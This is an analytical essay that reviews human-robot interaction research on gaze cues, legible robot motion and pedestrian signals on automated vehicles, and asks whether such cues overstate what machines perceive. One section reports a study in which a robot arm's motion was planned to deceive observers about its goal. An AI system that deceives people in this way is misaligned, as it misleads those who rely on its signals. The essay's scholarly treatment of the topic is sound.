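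Many people pay no attention to the robot's head. Twelve of Moon and colleagues' participants commented that they had noticed no difference between the handovers. In *Deliberate Delays During Robot-to-Human Handovers Improve Compliance With Gaze Communication*, Admoni, Dragan and colleagues (2014) had a robot hold on to the object until it had finished looking where the person was meant to look. The delay drew people's attention back to the robot's head, and they complied with its gaze more often, even when this meant doing something counterintuitive.

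How much people rely on a robot's gaze also depends on how useful it has been. In *Predictions and goals modulate use of partner's gaze during joint action* (Perez-Osorio, Wiese and colleagues, 2026), 49 people sorted coloured cubes opposite an iCub. A screen showed two bars, each partly blue and partly yellow, and the participant had to put a blue cube on the side of the bluer bar. On hard trials the bars differed by only 1 to 4 percentage points. Before the participant could respond, iCub looked towards one side, which was the correct side on 80% of trials for one group and 50% for the other.

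Only the group with the reliable robot made fewer errors when the robot's gaze was right than when it was wrong, and only on the hard trials. In a second experiment, a sound indicated which object the task called for, and the robot's gaze sped up people's responses only if it looked towards that object. People seem to rely on the gaze more when it is more useful to them, much as Thellman and Ziemke's viewers revised their expectations after seeing Pepper point to the wrong container.

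Feedback after every trial showed whether each answer was correct, which was enough to teach people that the 80% robot's gaze was useful. Participants who relied on the gaze may well have thought the robot could see the bars, but they could have relied on it without believing this, just as someone can rely on a barometer without knowing how it works. The robot did not need to see the bars, because the experimenters had programmed how often it would be right.

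*The temporal context of eye contact influences perceptions of communicative intent* (2025) cites earlier experiments by the same research group in which a human's gaze helped people predict actions but a robot's did not. A robot's gaze seems to help with prediction in some tasks but not others, and most of the experiments where it helped made the gaze informative or timed it closely to an action.

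### Believing that the robot sees

None of these results measures what people thought the robot could see, and neither does the following finding about eye contact. In an experiment that Belkaid and colleagues published in 2021, 40 people played Chicken against iCub, a game in which two simulated cars drive towards each other and each player chooses whether to give way or keep going. IIT's *When humans play with a humanoid robot, they delay their decisions* reports that people took longer to choose when iCub looked them in the eye than when it looked away.

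One group of players received eye contact from the robot on most trials, and the other group on fewer. Yale Scientific, a magazine, reports that the group with less eye contact played a more self-oriented strategy. The researchers also recorded brain activity, and Kompatsiari, who worked on the study, interprets the pattern during eye contact as a sign that players were working to filter out an irrelevant signal. On that interpretation, the robot's eyes distracted players, which could have happened even if they were sure that the robot saw nothing.

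Marchesi and colleagues' other experiment measured people's views of the robot more directly. Participants watched three short documentaries beside an iCub. In the sociable version, the robot greeted them, made eye contact and reacted to the films with sounds and facial expressions. In the mechanical version, it talked about its calibration and beeped. Before and after the films, participants looked at pictures of iCub in everyday scenes and moved a slider between a mechanical explanation of its behaviour and one that referred to mental states.

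With the sociable robot, the average score moved towards mental states, from 41.7 to 54.1 in Italy and from 42.8 to 48.6 in Singapore. With the mechanical robot, it barely changed. This suggests that a robot's behaviour can make people more likely to explain it by mental states. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of gaze, because the two versions also differed in speech, sounds and expressions. The test is about mental states in general, so a higher score doesn't mean that people thought the robot could see better.

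The robot did not watch the films in either version. Programmers had timed its reactions to each film's climax. The mechanical robot went through a routine of preparing its cameras to receive images from the screen, although the experimenters had switched the cameras off, so the supposedly neutral version also included a cue that overstated what the robot could perceive.

Admoni, Hayes and colleagues, in *Are You Looking At Me?*, note that earlier studies had shown that people follow and understand a robot's gaze, but that none had directly investigated which kind of gaze best makes a robot seem attentive. They compared short, frequent glances with longer, rarer stares. A study like this measures whether people believe a robot is attending to them, which they could believe because they think it is attending to their voice, or to their position as measured by a laser.

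To test whether people can tell a responsive gaze from a scripted one, researchers would need to vary only the responsiveness. They could adapt a method from *Eyes on the Mind*, a study with a virtual character. Participants looked at one of two objects, and the character then looked at the same object or the other one after a delay of 0 to 4 seconds. Participants rated how strongly the character's reaction seemed related to their own gaze.

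Researchers could have one group meet a robot that tracks their faces and a second group meet the same robot replaying the movements it made for the first, then ask both groups what the robot had seen. The two gazes would have the same speed, range and rhythm, but only the first would depend on the person in front of the robot. None of the experiments above used this design. Kompatsiari and colleagues came close by using a robot that could locate people's eyes, but they compared eye contact with no eye contact, and a preset gaze can also produce eye contact. In 2026, Hessels and Fang were still proposing that researchers vary the link between a robot's gaze and its sensors to test how this affects people's interpretations.

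### A head that turns towards a voice

Suppose a robot has microphones and a camera in its head, and a woman standing to its left says hello. The robot's software estimates where the sound came from and turns the head that way. The room is dim, so the face detector finds nothing, and the head stays where it is. To the woman, the robot appears to have heard her and looked at her.

If a woman says "hello" to a robot and it immediately turns towards her, she can reasonably infer that her voice caused the turn. She can be more confident if the same thing happens when she speaks from somewhere else, although a hidden operator could still be responsible. If she knows where the camera is, she can infer that it now points roughly towards her. She cannot infer that the robot has found her face, that it can distinguish her from a radio or that it understood "hello".

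Bayes' rule shows how much the turn should affect her belief that the robot has found her face. It multiplies the odds she would have given beforehand, for a camera pointing at her in this light, by a ratio:

odds after the turn = odds before × P(turn, if it finds her face) / P(turn, if it does not).

This robot turns towards any sound, so the probability of a turn is 1 whether or not it then finds a face. The turn is therefore no evidence that it has found hers. But she doesn't know how the robot works. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the robot turns towards any sound or that it turns only when it has found a face, perhaps with a second camera she can't see. For her, the probability of a turn without a face is then one half, so a turn is twice as likely if the robot has found her face. If she started at even odds, she should now be about 67% confident that it has. She is wrong,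 but her reasoning is sound given what she knows. If a door then slams and the robot turns to it, she should go back to 50%.

A person talking to a robot can test what its head is following by going silent and stepping to one side. If the head stays still until she speaks again, it is probably following sound. If it follows her while she is silent, something other than her voice is guiding it, possibly a face tracker, a motion detector or a person controlling the robot from a screen.

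The difference matters when she uses anything other than her voice. If the robot asks whether she needs help and she nods, it will miss the answer and may ask again. If she holds up a ticket, it may not react. On a robot like Pepper, which has a separate light to show that it has detected a person, she could check that light instead of relying on the direction of the head. Even if the robot has found no face, it may still have a picture of her, because the camera is pointing at her.

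## Does readable motion make a robot seem more aware than it is?

A robot with no head or eyes can still reveal which object it is about to take, because people read the path of its arm much as they read Robovie's glances. Engineers now deliberately plan paths that people can read this way. A movement that shows people early what a robot is going to do may also convince them that the robot knows what is around it, whether or not it does.

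### Legible and predictable paths

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguished legible motion from predictable motion in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*. Motion is legible if someone who does not know the robot's goal can infer it quickly and confidently. Motion is predictable if it matches what someone who already knows the goal would expect. When two bottles stand close together, a robot hand that moves straight to the one on the right is predictable, but for most of the way an observer can't tell which bottle it is heading for. A hand that first swings out to the right is more legible but less predictable.

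The mathematics is set out in full in a later journal article by Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*. Their model assumes that an observer expects the robot to move efficiently, which means at the lowest cost, where the cost might be the length of the path. For each possible goal, the observer compares the cheapest route that includes the movement so far with the cheapest route from the start. The cost of the movement so far is the same for every goal, so it cancels out and leaves

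P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(goal) × exp(cost from the start − cost from here),

where each cost is that of the cheapest route to that goal.

Suppose the two bottles are equally likely goals and the cost of reaching each from the start is the same. If the hand moves to a point where the cost of reaching the left bottle is 0.2 higher than the cost of reaching the right one, the observer gives the right bottle a probability of 55%. If the difference is 1.4, the probability is 80%. Swinging out to the right makes the right bottle seem more likely because it raises the cost of reaching the left one. Animators have long used exaggeration to make actions clear. The robot's exaggeration emerged when Dragan and Srinivasa searched for the path with the best legibility score, without their programming it in.

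That score is the probability of the true goal, averaged over the movement with more weight on the early moments:

legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to *t*) *f*(*t*) d*t* / ∫ *f*(*t*) d*t*.

One choice for the weight is *f*(*t*) = *T* − *t*, where *T* is the duration of the movement. The following invented example uses four moments instead of a continuous path.

| Moment | Weight | Probability of the true goal, direct reach | Probability of the true goal, exaggerated reach |
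|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Weighted average | | 0.60 | 0.77 |

For the direct reach, the calculation is (4 × 0.50 + 3 × 0.55 + 2 × 0.70 + 1 × 0.95) / 10 = 0.60.

The score depends only on the possible goals, the path and the cost function, not on what the robot senses. An arm with no camera that replays a stored path therefore scores as well as an arm that follows the same path while tracking the bottle. If somebody takes the bottle away, the arm with no camera will reach just as clearly for the empty spot. The score also doesn't depend on whether anyone is watching, so the arm would exaggerate its motion just as much in an empty room.

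Some newer planners do need information about people. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026), a robot in a hallway chooses its path partly by predicting where pedestrians will walk, so it needs data on their positions. But its model of what pedestrians infer still uses only the robot's possible intentions and the cost of its path.

### How well people read the paths

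For their first experiment, Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online to watch videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a person reaching for one of two objects. The researchers cropped out the person's head so that gaze couldn't reveal the goal. Some viewers had to stop the video as soon as they knew the goal, and they scored more points for being right earlier.

Viewers scored 6.75 on average with the legible paths and 5.73 with the direct ones (p = .019), compared with 2.5 for guessing at random moments. The type of path explained only about 2% of the variation in scores. One reason may be that the paths were not very different. For HERB, the model scored the legible path 0.67 and the direct path 0.63.

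A second experiment tested how far a robot should exaggerate its motion, using seven paths for the dot. Viewers' scores rose with exaggeration up to a moderate amount, then levelled off. In a follow-up, 90 people watched only the first half of a movement. Those who saw the most exaggerated path were less confident about the goal than those who saw the moderate one, and more inclined to think the dot was heading for neither object. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore recommend limiting how inefficient a legible path may be.

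None of these viewers had to say what the robot could see. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites other studies in which legible motion increased people's trust, comfort and sense of safety. People might feel safer because they know where the arm is going, or because they believe it will avoid them. Only the second reason involves a belief about what the robot perceives, and researchers can't tell from a safety rating which reason applies.

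### Animated forethought and reactions

Stillness can make a robot seem less active than it is. Robots often stand still while they compute a movement and then start abruptly. Takayama, Dooley and Ju (2011), who wanted to make this hidden activity visible, report in *Expressing Thought* that even robotics researchers have mistaken a computing robot for an idle one and narrowly escaped a moving arm.

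Dooley, an animator at Pixar, made clips of a PR2 robot opening a door, delivering a drink, ushering someone into a room and asking for help plugging itself in. In some clips the robot showed forethought. It looked in the direction it was about to turn and shifted its body slightly before acting, and at the door it looked around the handle and scratched its head. In some clips it reacted to the outcome, rolling away briskly after a success and slumping off slowly after a failure. Each of 273 people saw two successes and two failures by a robot that showed forethought, reactions, both or neither.

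The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7. Takayama and colleagues combined competence and intelligence into one rating because people's answers to the two were so similar.

| What varied | What people rated | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | How sure they were of what the robot was trying to do | 5.20 | 5.69 |
| Forethought | Appeal | 4.27 | 4.83 |
| Forethought | Approachability | 4.54 | 5.05 |
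| Reaction | Competence and intelligence | 3.86 | 4.72 |
| Success | Competence and intelligence | 3.86 | 4.74 |

Forethought made people surer of their interpretations but not measurably more accurate. Takayama and colleagues counted a description as correct if it contained one of two expected verbs, such as "open" or "enter" for the door, and forethought had no significant effect on accuracy (p = .37). This test was crude and could have missed a real improvement, since only 29% of descriptions of the ushering clip counted as correct, compared with 84% for the door. Forethought also had no significant effect on how competent the robot seemed.

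Reactions raised the robots' apparent competence by almost as much as success did. The robots that reacted had succeeded no more often than those that didn't, so apparent competence rose independently of success, at least on average. Takayama and colleagues conclude that a robot can make a failure look less bad by acknowledging it. However, they report the benefit only as an average over successes and failures, so it may have been smaller after failures than that average suggests.

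A robot that slumps after spilling a drink seems to have noticed the spill. In the clips, only the animator knew what had happened. A real robot would need some way to detect the outcome in order to look pleased after successes and disappointed after failures, so a reaction that keeps matching the outcome is fairly good evidence of perception. But a robot can look pleased after every delivery without detecting whether the delivery succeeded. If it delivers 19 out of 20 drinks successfully, its reaction will be appropriate just as often, and a customer who sees it only a few times will probably never learn that the reaction doesn't depend on the outcome.

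Forethought is even easier to fake, because a designer can add a head scratch before any stored action. Takayama and colleagues suggest that a robot's software could trigger the expression just before a task. People would then get an accurate warning that the robot is about to move, which addresses the original danger. But the robot would already have chosen its task, so anyone who thought it was still deciding would be wrong, as with Pepper's "Thinking Expression".

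### A lamp that looks curious

Researchers at Apple have applied these ideas to a robot without a face. Hu, Sivapurapu and colleagues (2025), in *ELEGNT*, describe a desk lamp with a six-jointed arm and a head that contains a light, a projector and a camera. A second camera points down. They propose that such a robot should choose movements that maximise

functional utility + γ × expressive utility,

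where functional utility measures whether it reaches its goal, expressive utility measures how well it conveys intention, attention, attitude and emotion, and γ sets how much expression counts. With γ at zero, the lamp just does its job.

To compare expressive with plain movement, Hu and colleagues showed 21 people from their own organisation videos of a lamp doing six tasks. Designers and animators had prepared all the movements in advance. On a scale from 0 to 100, the expressive lamp's ratings averaged 56 and the plain lamp's averaged 29. The difference was largest for whether the lamp seemed to have a character and smallest for intelligence. In the three practical tasks, such as lighting an object for a photograph, the intelligence ratings did not differ significantly.

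The overall difference in ratings may overstate the benefit of expressive movement. The plain lamp stayed still when it played music, while the expressive one danced, so any movement, expressive or not, might have raised the ratings.

Viewers' comments show more clearly what they thought the lamp perceived. When it turned to the window during a conversation, one viewer described it as "checking the weather outside". Another liked how it looked back at the person as if to ask whether the light was right. One viewer thought even the plain lamp seemed to be looking at the same note as the person. But expressive movement can also make a robot seem less aware, and one viewer thought that constant motion implied a lack of attention.

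One participant believed the lamp had no camera in its head and so was only pretending to look at some notes. The head does have a camera, but the movement was pre-recorded and did not depend on the camera's images. The participant was right to doubt the look, but for the wrong reason. If software had used the camera to find the notes, the same movement would have been an accurate cue, and this participant would still have called it fake. Hu and colleagues recommend planning a robot's gaze together with the placement of its cameras. This would make the look more plausible but would not guarantee that the robot processes the images.

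*Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) links a robot's movement to what its software has inferred. In shared autonomy, a person and a program control a robot together, and the program has to guess what the person is trying to do. The robot moves in a way that reveals its current guess, and the share of control it takes signals how confident it is. A person who sees the arm veer towards the wrong cup can correct it early. Here the motion is evidence of what the robot has understood as well as where it is going, because the arm would move differently if the program had guessed differently.

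### Motion that hides a goal

An engineer who can calculate which goal people will infer from a robot's motion can also make them infer the wrong one. In *Deceptive robot motion*, Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015) used the same observer model to search for the path that minimises the probability the observer assigns to the true goal. With two objects on a table, the resulting path exaggerates the movement towards the wrong object, then turns to the right one at the last moment. When they asked six untrained people to draw deceptive paths, 67% of the drawings also exaggerated the movement towards the wrong object.

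In an experiment with 313 people, an exaggerated path misled viewers more than one that switched between the objects or one that stayed ambiguous. In another experiment, 120 people saw a real robot arm, and the deceptive path again misled far more of them than the direct one did. Some who noticed the arm change course still explained it innocently, for example by saying that it was adjusting its angle.

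Dragan and colleagues then had 12 people play against the robot. Each player had to work out which of two bottles the robot was reaching for and grab that bottle first. The robot reached directly in two practice rounds and deceptively in the third. Seven players thought the deception was intentional. Of the other five, three attributed the odd movement to the mechanics of the arm and two to a programmer. Players' trust in the robot fell (p < .01), and they rated it a better opponent. Their ratings of its intelligence rose by 0.75 points out of 7, but with so few players this could be chance (p = .11).

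Players who see a deliberate trick have reason to think that the robot is tracking what they believe. But the robot's model of an observer was general and contained no information about the particular player, so the arm would have made the same feint if the player's eyes had been shut. A player who felt outwitted was right that someone had designed the movement to mislead, but the robot was not tracking their reaction.

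Simple feints also become less effective with repetition. In the last study, 51 people watched a dot approach its goal six times. Exaggeration fooled everyone in the first round but far fewer by the sixth, because a robot that always points to the wrong object is as informative as one that always points to the right one. Mixing honest and deceptive paths misled people more often overall.

Later planners give designers finer control over motion. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a way to adjust how clearly a movement shows the robot's goal, and *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) uses the same observer model to plan for several onlookers at once.

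### Motion that shows what a robot cannot do

Movement can also correct an exaggerated idea of a robot's abilities. In *Expressing Robot Incapability* (2018), Kwon, Huang and Dragan had robots show both what they were trying to do and why they couldn't do it. Earlier robots had repeated the failed action or moved back and forth in front of an obstacle. The new method computes an attempt that fails but is easy to interpret. A robot that cannot lift a heavy box might grip it and strain upwards, showing onlookers that it is trying to lift the box and that the box is too heavy. People were significantly better at identifying both the goal and the cause of failure with this method than when the robot repeated the failed action.

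Such a movement accurately shows the limits of the robot's body, but it may still make the robot seem to perceive more than it does. The straining robot appears to have discovered that the box is too heavy. It might have measured the load in its joints, or a programmer might have labelled the box as too heavy in advance. If someone swapped the box for a light one, only a robot that measured the load would detect the change. Acted effort can also look false. When Apple's lamp stretched towards a place it could not reach, one viewer disliked the way it tried to gain momentum because it "seems fake".

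### Is it enough to be honest about the goal?

Designers of readable motion could argue that it is meant only to show what the robot is going to do, that it shows this accurately, and that people who also conclude the robot is alert or careful are adding something the design didn't convey. For legible paths, this is a reasonable defence. The score rewards a path only for making people believe in the true goal, and Dragan and Srinivasa's viewers did recognise that goal sooner. Often the goal is all people need to know, as when someone who wants the left bottle sees that the arm is going for the right one.

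The defence doesn't cover every movement that makes a robot seem readable. A scratch of the head or a curious tilt conveys little about the robot's goal, and Takayama and colleagues found no clear sign that showing forethought helped people identify it, though it did increase their confidence and their liking for the robot. If such a movement also suggests that the robot is thinking or looking when it isn't, the designer can't justify it on the grounds that it accurately conveys the goal.

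Even a legible path may suggest more than the robot's goal. After HERB's direct path matched people's expectations no better than the legible one, Dragan and Srinivasa asked five more people how they thought the robot would reach. Two expected the hand to swing out to the right because of the other object. One thought the hand was so big that it would otherwise knock the object over, and the other thought the robot would be more careful than a person. The legible path also swings out to the right, so these two would probably have taken it as a sign that the robot had noticed the object and was avoiding it.

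It would be risky to conclude from the bottles that the arm also keeps well away from objects, or hands, that aren't among its possible goals. A legible path bends away from the other possible goals, but it does not keep a greater distance from everything else. In one of Dragan and Srinivasa's simulations, it passed closer to an obstacle than people would expect, because doing so made the goal clearer.

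Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, treat legibility and users' understanding of a robot's limits as separate requirements. They would score legibility much as Dragan and Srinivasa do, but they would also ask users to estimate limits such as the robot's sensing range, compare the answers with the real values, and report overestimates and underestimates separately. A robot could score very well on legibility even if users badly misjudge its limits. Suppose two arms follow the same legible path, but only one has sensors that stop it when a hand gets in the way. Users' estimates would show whether they wrongly believe the other arm would stop too.

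People reached for a bottle sooner when the PR2 robot looked at the handover location, and an arm that reveals its goal early might similarly encourage someone to reach past it. That person would be assuming that the arm is going to the right-hand bottle and that it will stop if they misjudge the gap. The legible path is good evidence of where the arm is going, but it is no evidence that the arm will stop.

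## What happens when a vehicle signals that it has seen a pedestrian?

Someone who steps in front of a moving car has to believe that it will stop. If a person is driving, the pedestrian can look for a nod, a wave or eye contact. In *External Human–Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicle-to-Pedestrian Communication*, Rouchitsas and Alm (2019) describe how road users rely on such informal signals to acknowledge each other and settle who goes first. An automated vehicle may have nobody in the driver's seat, or somebody who is reading. Carmakers and researchers have therefore proposed external vehicle displays, which use lights, text, symbols or eyes to communicate with people outside the car.

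The absence of a driver may not matter much to pedestrians. *Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers* (2019) disputes the premise that they depend on eye contact, and suggests that the vehicle's movement may matter more. In a field test that Rouchitsas and Alm review, people crossed in front of a car whose grille displayed either its speed or a crossing sign. The display didn't make their decisions measurably faster, and most said they had relied on the car's distance and speed. People already use a vehicle's movement as a cue, so a display adds a second one, and it becomes dangerous if they stop checking the movement.

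### Four messages

A display can signal that the car is driving itself, that it has detected a pedestrian, that it will yield, or that the pedestrian may cross. Each message in the table depends on more conditions than the one above it.

| Message | Example | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| The car is driving itself | A steady turquoise light | Software is in control |
| It has detected you | A drawing of an eye on the grille | The sensors have picked you up and the software has recognised a person |
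| It will yield to you | A light that sweeps across the grille | It has detected you, plans to stop before it reaches you and can brake in time |
| You may cross | The word "WALK" | It will yield to you, and nothing else on the road will hit you |

If a car turns on a light when it detects a pedestrian, how often the light misleads people depends on what they take it to mean. In an invented example, the car yields to 98% of the people it detects, and the rest of the road is clear 95% of the times it yields. The light is always right if people take it to mean "detected". It is right 98% of the time if they take it to mean "will yield", and 0.98 × 0.95 ≈ 93% of the time if they take it to mean "you may cross".

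Rouchitsas and Alm repeat the recommendation that displays should not give advice, because several pedestrians near one car may need to do different things. Yet people seem to understand advice best. In one comparison of five designs that they review, the words "You Can Cross" let viewers judge most accurately whether a car was yielding. But advice is also the message that a car's sensors are least able to support, since they may not cover everything that could hit the pedestrian.

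Studies have found mixed results on whether people would rather know that a car has detected them or what it will do next. Pedestrians and cyclists at live demonstrations of an automated vehicle ranked detection higher, while participants in a parking-garage experiment ranked the car's next action higher. Knowing they have been detected doesn't tell people whether to cross, because a car can detect someone at the kerb and still have good reason to drive on.

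### Eyes on cars

In *Eyes on a car*, Chang, Toda and colleagues (2017) used a single signal to show both that a car had detected a pedestrian and that it would stop. They turned the headlamps of a car in virtual reality into eyes, which looked at the pedestrian if the car was going to stop and straight down the road if it wasn't. People took 2.03 seconds on average to decide whether to cross when the car had eyes, and 2.32 seconds when it didn't. A car at 30 km/h travels about 2.4 metres in that 0.29-second difference. Participants also felt safer when the eyes looked at them.

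Chang, Igarashi and other members of the group later put two large motorised eyes on a real golf cart. According to the University of Tokyo's *Can eyes on self-driving cars reduce accidents?* (2022), they covered the windscreen to hide the driver and filmed the cart with 360-degree cameras. Nine women and nine men, all Japanese and aged 18 to 49, then watched the scenes in virtual reality, playing someone in a hurry. Each participant decided 40 times whether to cross in front of the cart, with three seconds for each decision. In some scenes the cart had no eyes. In the others, a researcher pointed the eyes at the pedestrian if the cart was going to stop and away if it wasn't.

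Without the eyes, the men often crossed when the cart was not going to stop. The eyes reduced these errors, by as much as 64% according to *These Silly Eyes May Make Self-Driving Cars Safer, Researchers Say* (Holderith, 2022). The women made few dangerous crossings to begin with, and the eyes did not significantly reduce them. But they often waited when the cart was going to stop, and the eyes made this less common.

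Chang calls the difference between men and women clear and unexpected, but with nine people in each group, it could easily reflect who happened to take part. A simpler reading is that the vehicle's eyes reduced whichever error a person was prone to, since reckless people had more dangerous crossings to avoid and cautious people had more needless waits.

Any accurate signal might do the same. These eyes were always accurate because the researchers matched them to what the cart would do, and participants had to guess when the cart had no eyes. The experiment shows that people can use eyes to tell what a cart will do, but it doesn't show that eyes work better than a lamp. Other results that Rouchitsas and Alm review are less favorable to eyes. Text worked better than eyes in the comparison of five designs, and children aged seven to ten found a humanlike vehicle harder to interpret than any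 other design they saw.

The reasoning behind the golf cart's eyes, as quoted by ScienceAlert, is that "if the car is not looking at the pedestrian", it has not recognised the pedestrian. This would be true only if designers made the eyes depend on detection, and even then the car could be tracking several people while its eyes pointed at one. To the others, the eyes would understate what the car had detected, which is a fairly safe error because it leads people to wait.

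The 2017 design could produce the opposite error, which is the dangerous one. When a car was not going to stop, its headlamps pointed straight ahead, so a person already standing in its lane would see them pointing at him. He could conclude that the car had noticed him and would stop, even though the headlamps were only in their resting position.

Members of the same Tokyo group also used eyes to show where a car was heading. In *I am going this way*, Gui, Toda and colleagues (2022) found that people in virtual reality could distinguish five driving directions faster and with fewer errors from the eyes than from ordinary turn signals. On such a car, eyes that point at a pedestrian mean that the car is about to drive towards them. Someone who had learned what the golf cart's eyes meant would take the same signal as a sign that it was safe to cross.

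### When the display is wrong

The eyes on the golf cart never misled anyone, but people who often see a reliable signal like this may stop checking whether it is right. *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians’ Trust* defines overtrust as trust that exceeds a system's capabilities, and warns that it could lead pedestrians to pay too little attention to how a vehicle is moving.

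Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz (2019), in *Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles*, tested 18 people in virtual reality. Each walked along a pavement until a waste container blocked the way, then had to decide whether to step into the road as a car approached at 30 km/h. The researchers had explained that a green person on the car's grille meant the car would stop and a yellow hand meant it would drive on. Each participant completed 12 trials. For nine participants, the display was wrong once, in the ninth trial, when the car either showed the green person and kept going or showed the yellow hand and stopped.

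In the 207 trials with a correct display, everyone did what it indicated. In the nine trials with a wrong one, everyone waited, and the car hit nobody. All nine behaved as if they would cross only when the display and the car's movement agreed. Holländer and colleagues point out that people waited even for a car that had stopped completely, which suggests that the yellow hand on the display outweighed the car's movement. People also waited when the display showed a green person but the car kept going, so in those trials the movement outweighed the display.

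This is weak evidence that people are safe from a false "go" signal. The two kinds of error alternated between participants, so only four or five people faced the dangerous one. If a third of pedestrians would step out in that situation, there would be a 13 to 20% chance that none of those four or five did. The virtual street was also wider than the laboratory, and some participants were afraid of walking into a real wall.

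Ratings of safety, trust in the display and confidence in the car dropped sharply in the ninth trial and recovered in the tenth. This drop is better evidence that a single malfunction does serious damage than the significant differences between the two groups, which Holländer and colleagues also cite. Those differences are in the opposite direction, since the people who saw the error felt safer over all 12 trials (4.31 out of 5) than those who did not (3.88). Only two of the nine who saw the error later said that the car had not behaved as they expected, which Holländer and colleagues take as a possible sign of overtrust.

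A larger experiment gave people much more time to learn to trust the signal. In *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (2020), Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues had 60 people walk around in a room-sized simulator at the University of Leeds. A virtual car came round a blind corner at 48 km/h, and participants decided whether to cross a single-lane road in front of it. The car had a bright band of white light that pulsed when the car was going to yield. The researchers explained this in the consent form and added that a car with the light off might or might not yield.

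The experiment had four blocks of 12 trials. In each block, the car yielded with the light on six times, yielded with it off twice, and drove past with it off four times. The light came on one second before the car started to brake for half the participants, and one second after for the rest. An extra trial followed the third block, and another followed the fourth. In both, the light came on when the car was 38 metres away, but the car did not slow down and arrived 2.8 seconds later.

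Kaleefathullah and colleagues excluded seven people who had repeatedly walked in front of cars that weren't yielding, behavior the researchers considered unrealistic. The table covers the other 53.

| On the road as the car passed | Light usually came on before braking | Light usually came on after braking | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| First false signal | 10 of 28 | 9 of 25 | 19 of 53 (36%) |
| Second false signal | 0 of 28 | 5 of 25 | 5 of 53 (9%) |

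Some of these people noticed that the car wasn't slowing down and stepped back, but the car hit others. Kaleefathullah and colleagues don't give the number of collisions, but they report that some participants were more than a metre into the road. A 1.9-metre-wide car in the middle of a 4.19-metre lane leaves about 1.1 metres on each side.

The light almost certainly led these people to step into the road. Each of the 53 had already encountered 12 cars that drove past with the light off, and only four had been on the road during any of those encounters. Many started walking as soon as the light came on, before they could have seen whether the car was braking.

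They had good reason to trust the light because the experimenters had told them what it meant and it had been right all 18 times. A standard rule for estimating the chance of another success after *n* successes in a row, (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2), gives a 95% chance that it would be right again. A 5% risk of being hit is still far too high to accept for crossing a second or two earlier. But being hit in the simulator did no harm, and the cars made no sound that might have warned people. The share who would step out on a real street could be much lower. It could also be higher among people who are distracted or following a crowd.

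After the first false signal, trust fell to about 2 out of 10, then largely recovered within one trial. It stayed somewhat lower among people used to the early light, who also began to enter the road later than before. The second false signal misled no one in this group, but it misled a fifth of the people used to the late light.

Kaleefathullah and colleagues had expected the opposite, because when the light comes on after braking begins, people can immediately compare it with the car's movement. They speculate that the early light gave people enough time to learn to wait and check. Until someone repeats the result, a designer can't assume that delaying the light makes it safer.

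Another option is to connect the light to the brakes. Rouchitsas and Alm describe a test of a green lamp on the front of a car that lit up whenever the car slowed down. The lamp helped people notice braking sooner. Unlike the band in Leeds, a properly working lamp can't light up while the car is holding its speed. But a car that slows down won't necessarily stop. People who had got used to the lamp also became slower to notice braking without it, which would matter on a street where only some cars have one.

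### A signal meant for someone else

A display can mislead a pedestrian even if nothing malfunctions. Kaleefathullah and colleagues point out that when a car turns on its light for one person, someone it isn't going to stop for may see the light too.

Suppose a woman is waiting to cross, and a man is standing on the same kerb 15 metres closer to the car, behind a parked van. The car detects only the woman. It turns on its light and brakes as gently as it did in the Leeds simulator when it had the most room, at 2.24 metres per second squared, so as to stop three metres before her. It reaches the man 12 metres before its stopping point, at a speed of

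√(2 × 2.24 × 12) ≈ 7.3 metres per second, or about 26 km/h.

The light is accurate, because the car is yielding to somebody. If the man leans out, sees the light and steps into the road, the car could hit him at that speed unless it detects him in time to brake harder. Watching the car's movement might not protect him either, because the car is slowing down.

A car's eyes can point at the woman instead of the man, but at this distance the two directions are almost the same. If both people stand three metres to the side of the car's path and the car is 43 metres from the woman, eyes aimed at her point only about 2 degrees away from him. Hessels and Fang estimated that people feel looked at by another person anywhere within 2 to 4.5 degrees of the line of gaze. If the same holds for a car's eyes, the man would probably think they were looking at him. The angle grows as the car approaches, but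 by then he may have stepped out.

Holderith raises the related problem that a pair of eyes can look at only one person at a time. Eyes that darted between several people might reassure each of them in turn, although the car's plan might suit only one.

Kaleefathullah and colleagues recommend teaching pedestrians that a display may not be meant for them. Holländer and colleagues also call for training, and for an agreed design language like that of traffic signs. Training would help the man behind the van only if he remembered it at the kerb. It would also remove part of the display's benefit, because people who know a light might be for somebody else have to check the car's movement anyway.

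### What is on the road

Axios' *AV rollouts advancing, but their signals remain a work in progress* (November 2018) found no industry standard for how automated vehicles should signal their intentions, and no agreement that they would have to. Ford was testing a blinking screen above the windscreen, and Drive.ai was running vans in Texas with text on their sides. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, had no special signals on its cars.

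Waymo has since turned the rooftop dome that houses a laser scanner into a display. Waymo (2023) describes icons that show other road users when a passenger is getting in or out. TechSpot's *Waymo driverless cars will introduce new visual cues to state their intentions* describes two more messages, announced that October. Shifting grey and white rectangles mean the car intends to yield to pedestrians, and a yellow pedestrian symbol means someone is crossing.

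Neither message tells people what to do. The yellow symbol is accurate for anyone who reads it because it describes the road, and it would help a driver behind who can't see why the car has stopped. But a pedestrian might misread it, because in several of the experiments that Rouchitsas and Alm review, a walking figure on a car meant that it was safe to cross. The rectangles don't show which pedestrian the car is yielding to, and people have to learn what they mean because they resemble nothing in ordinary traffic.

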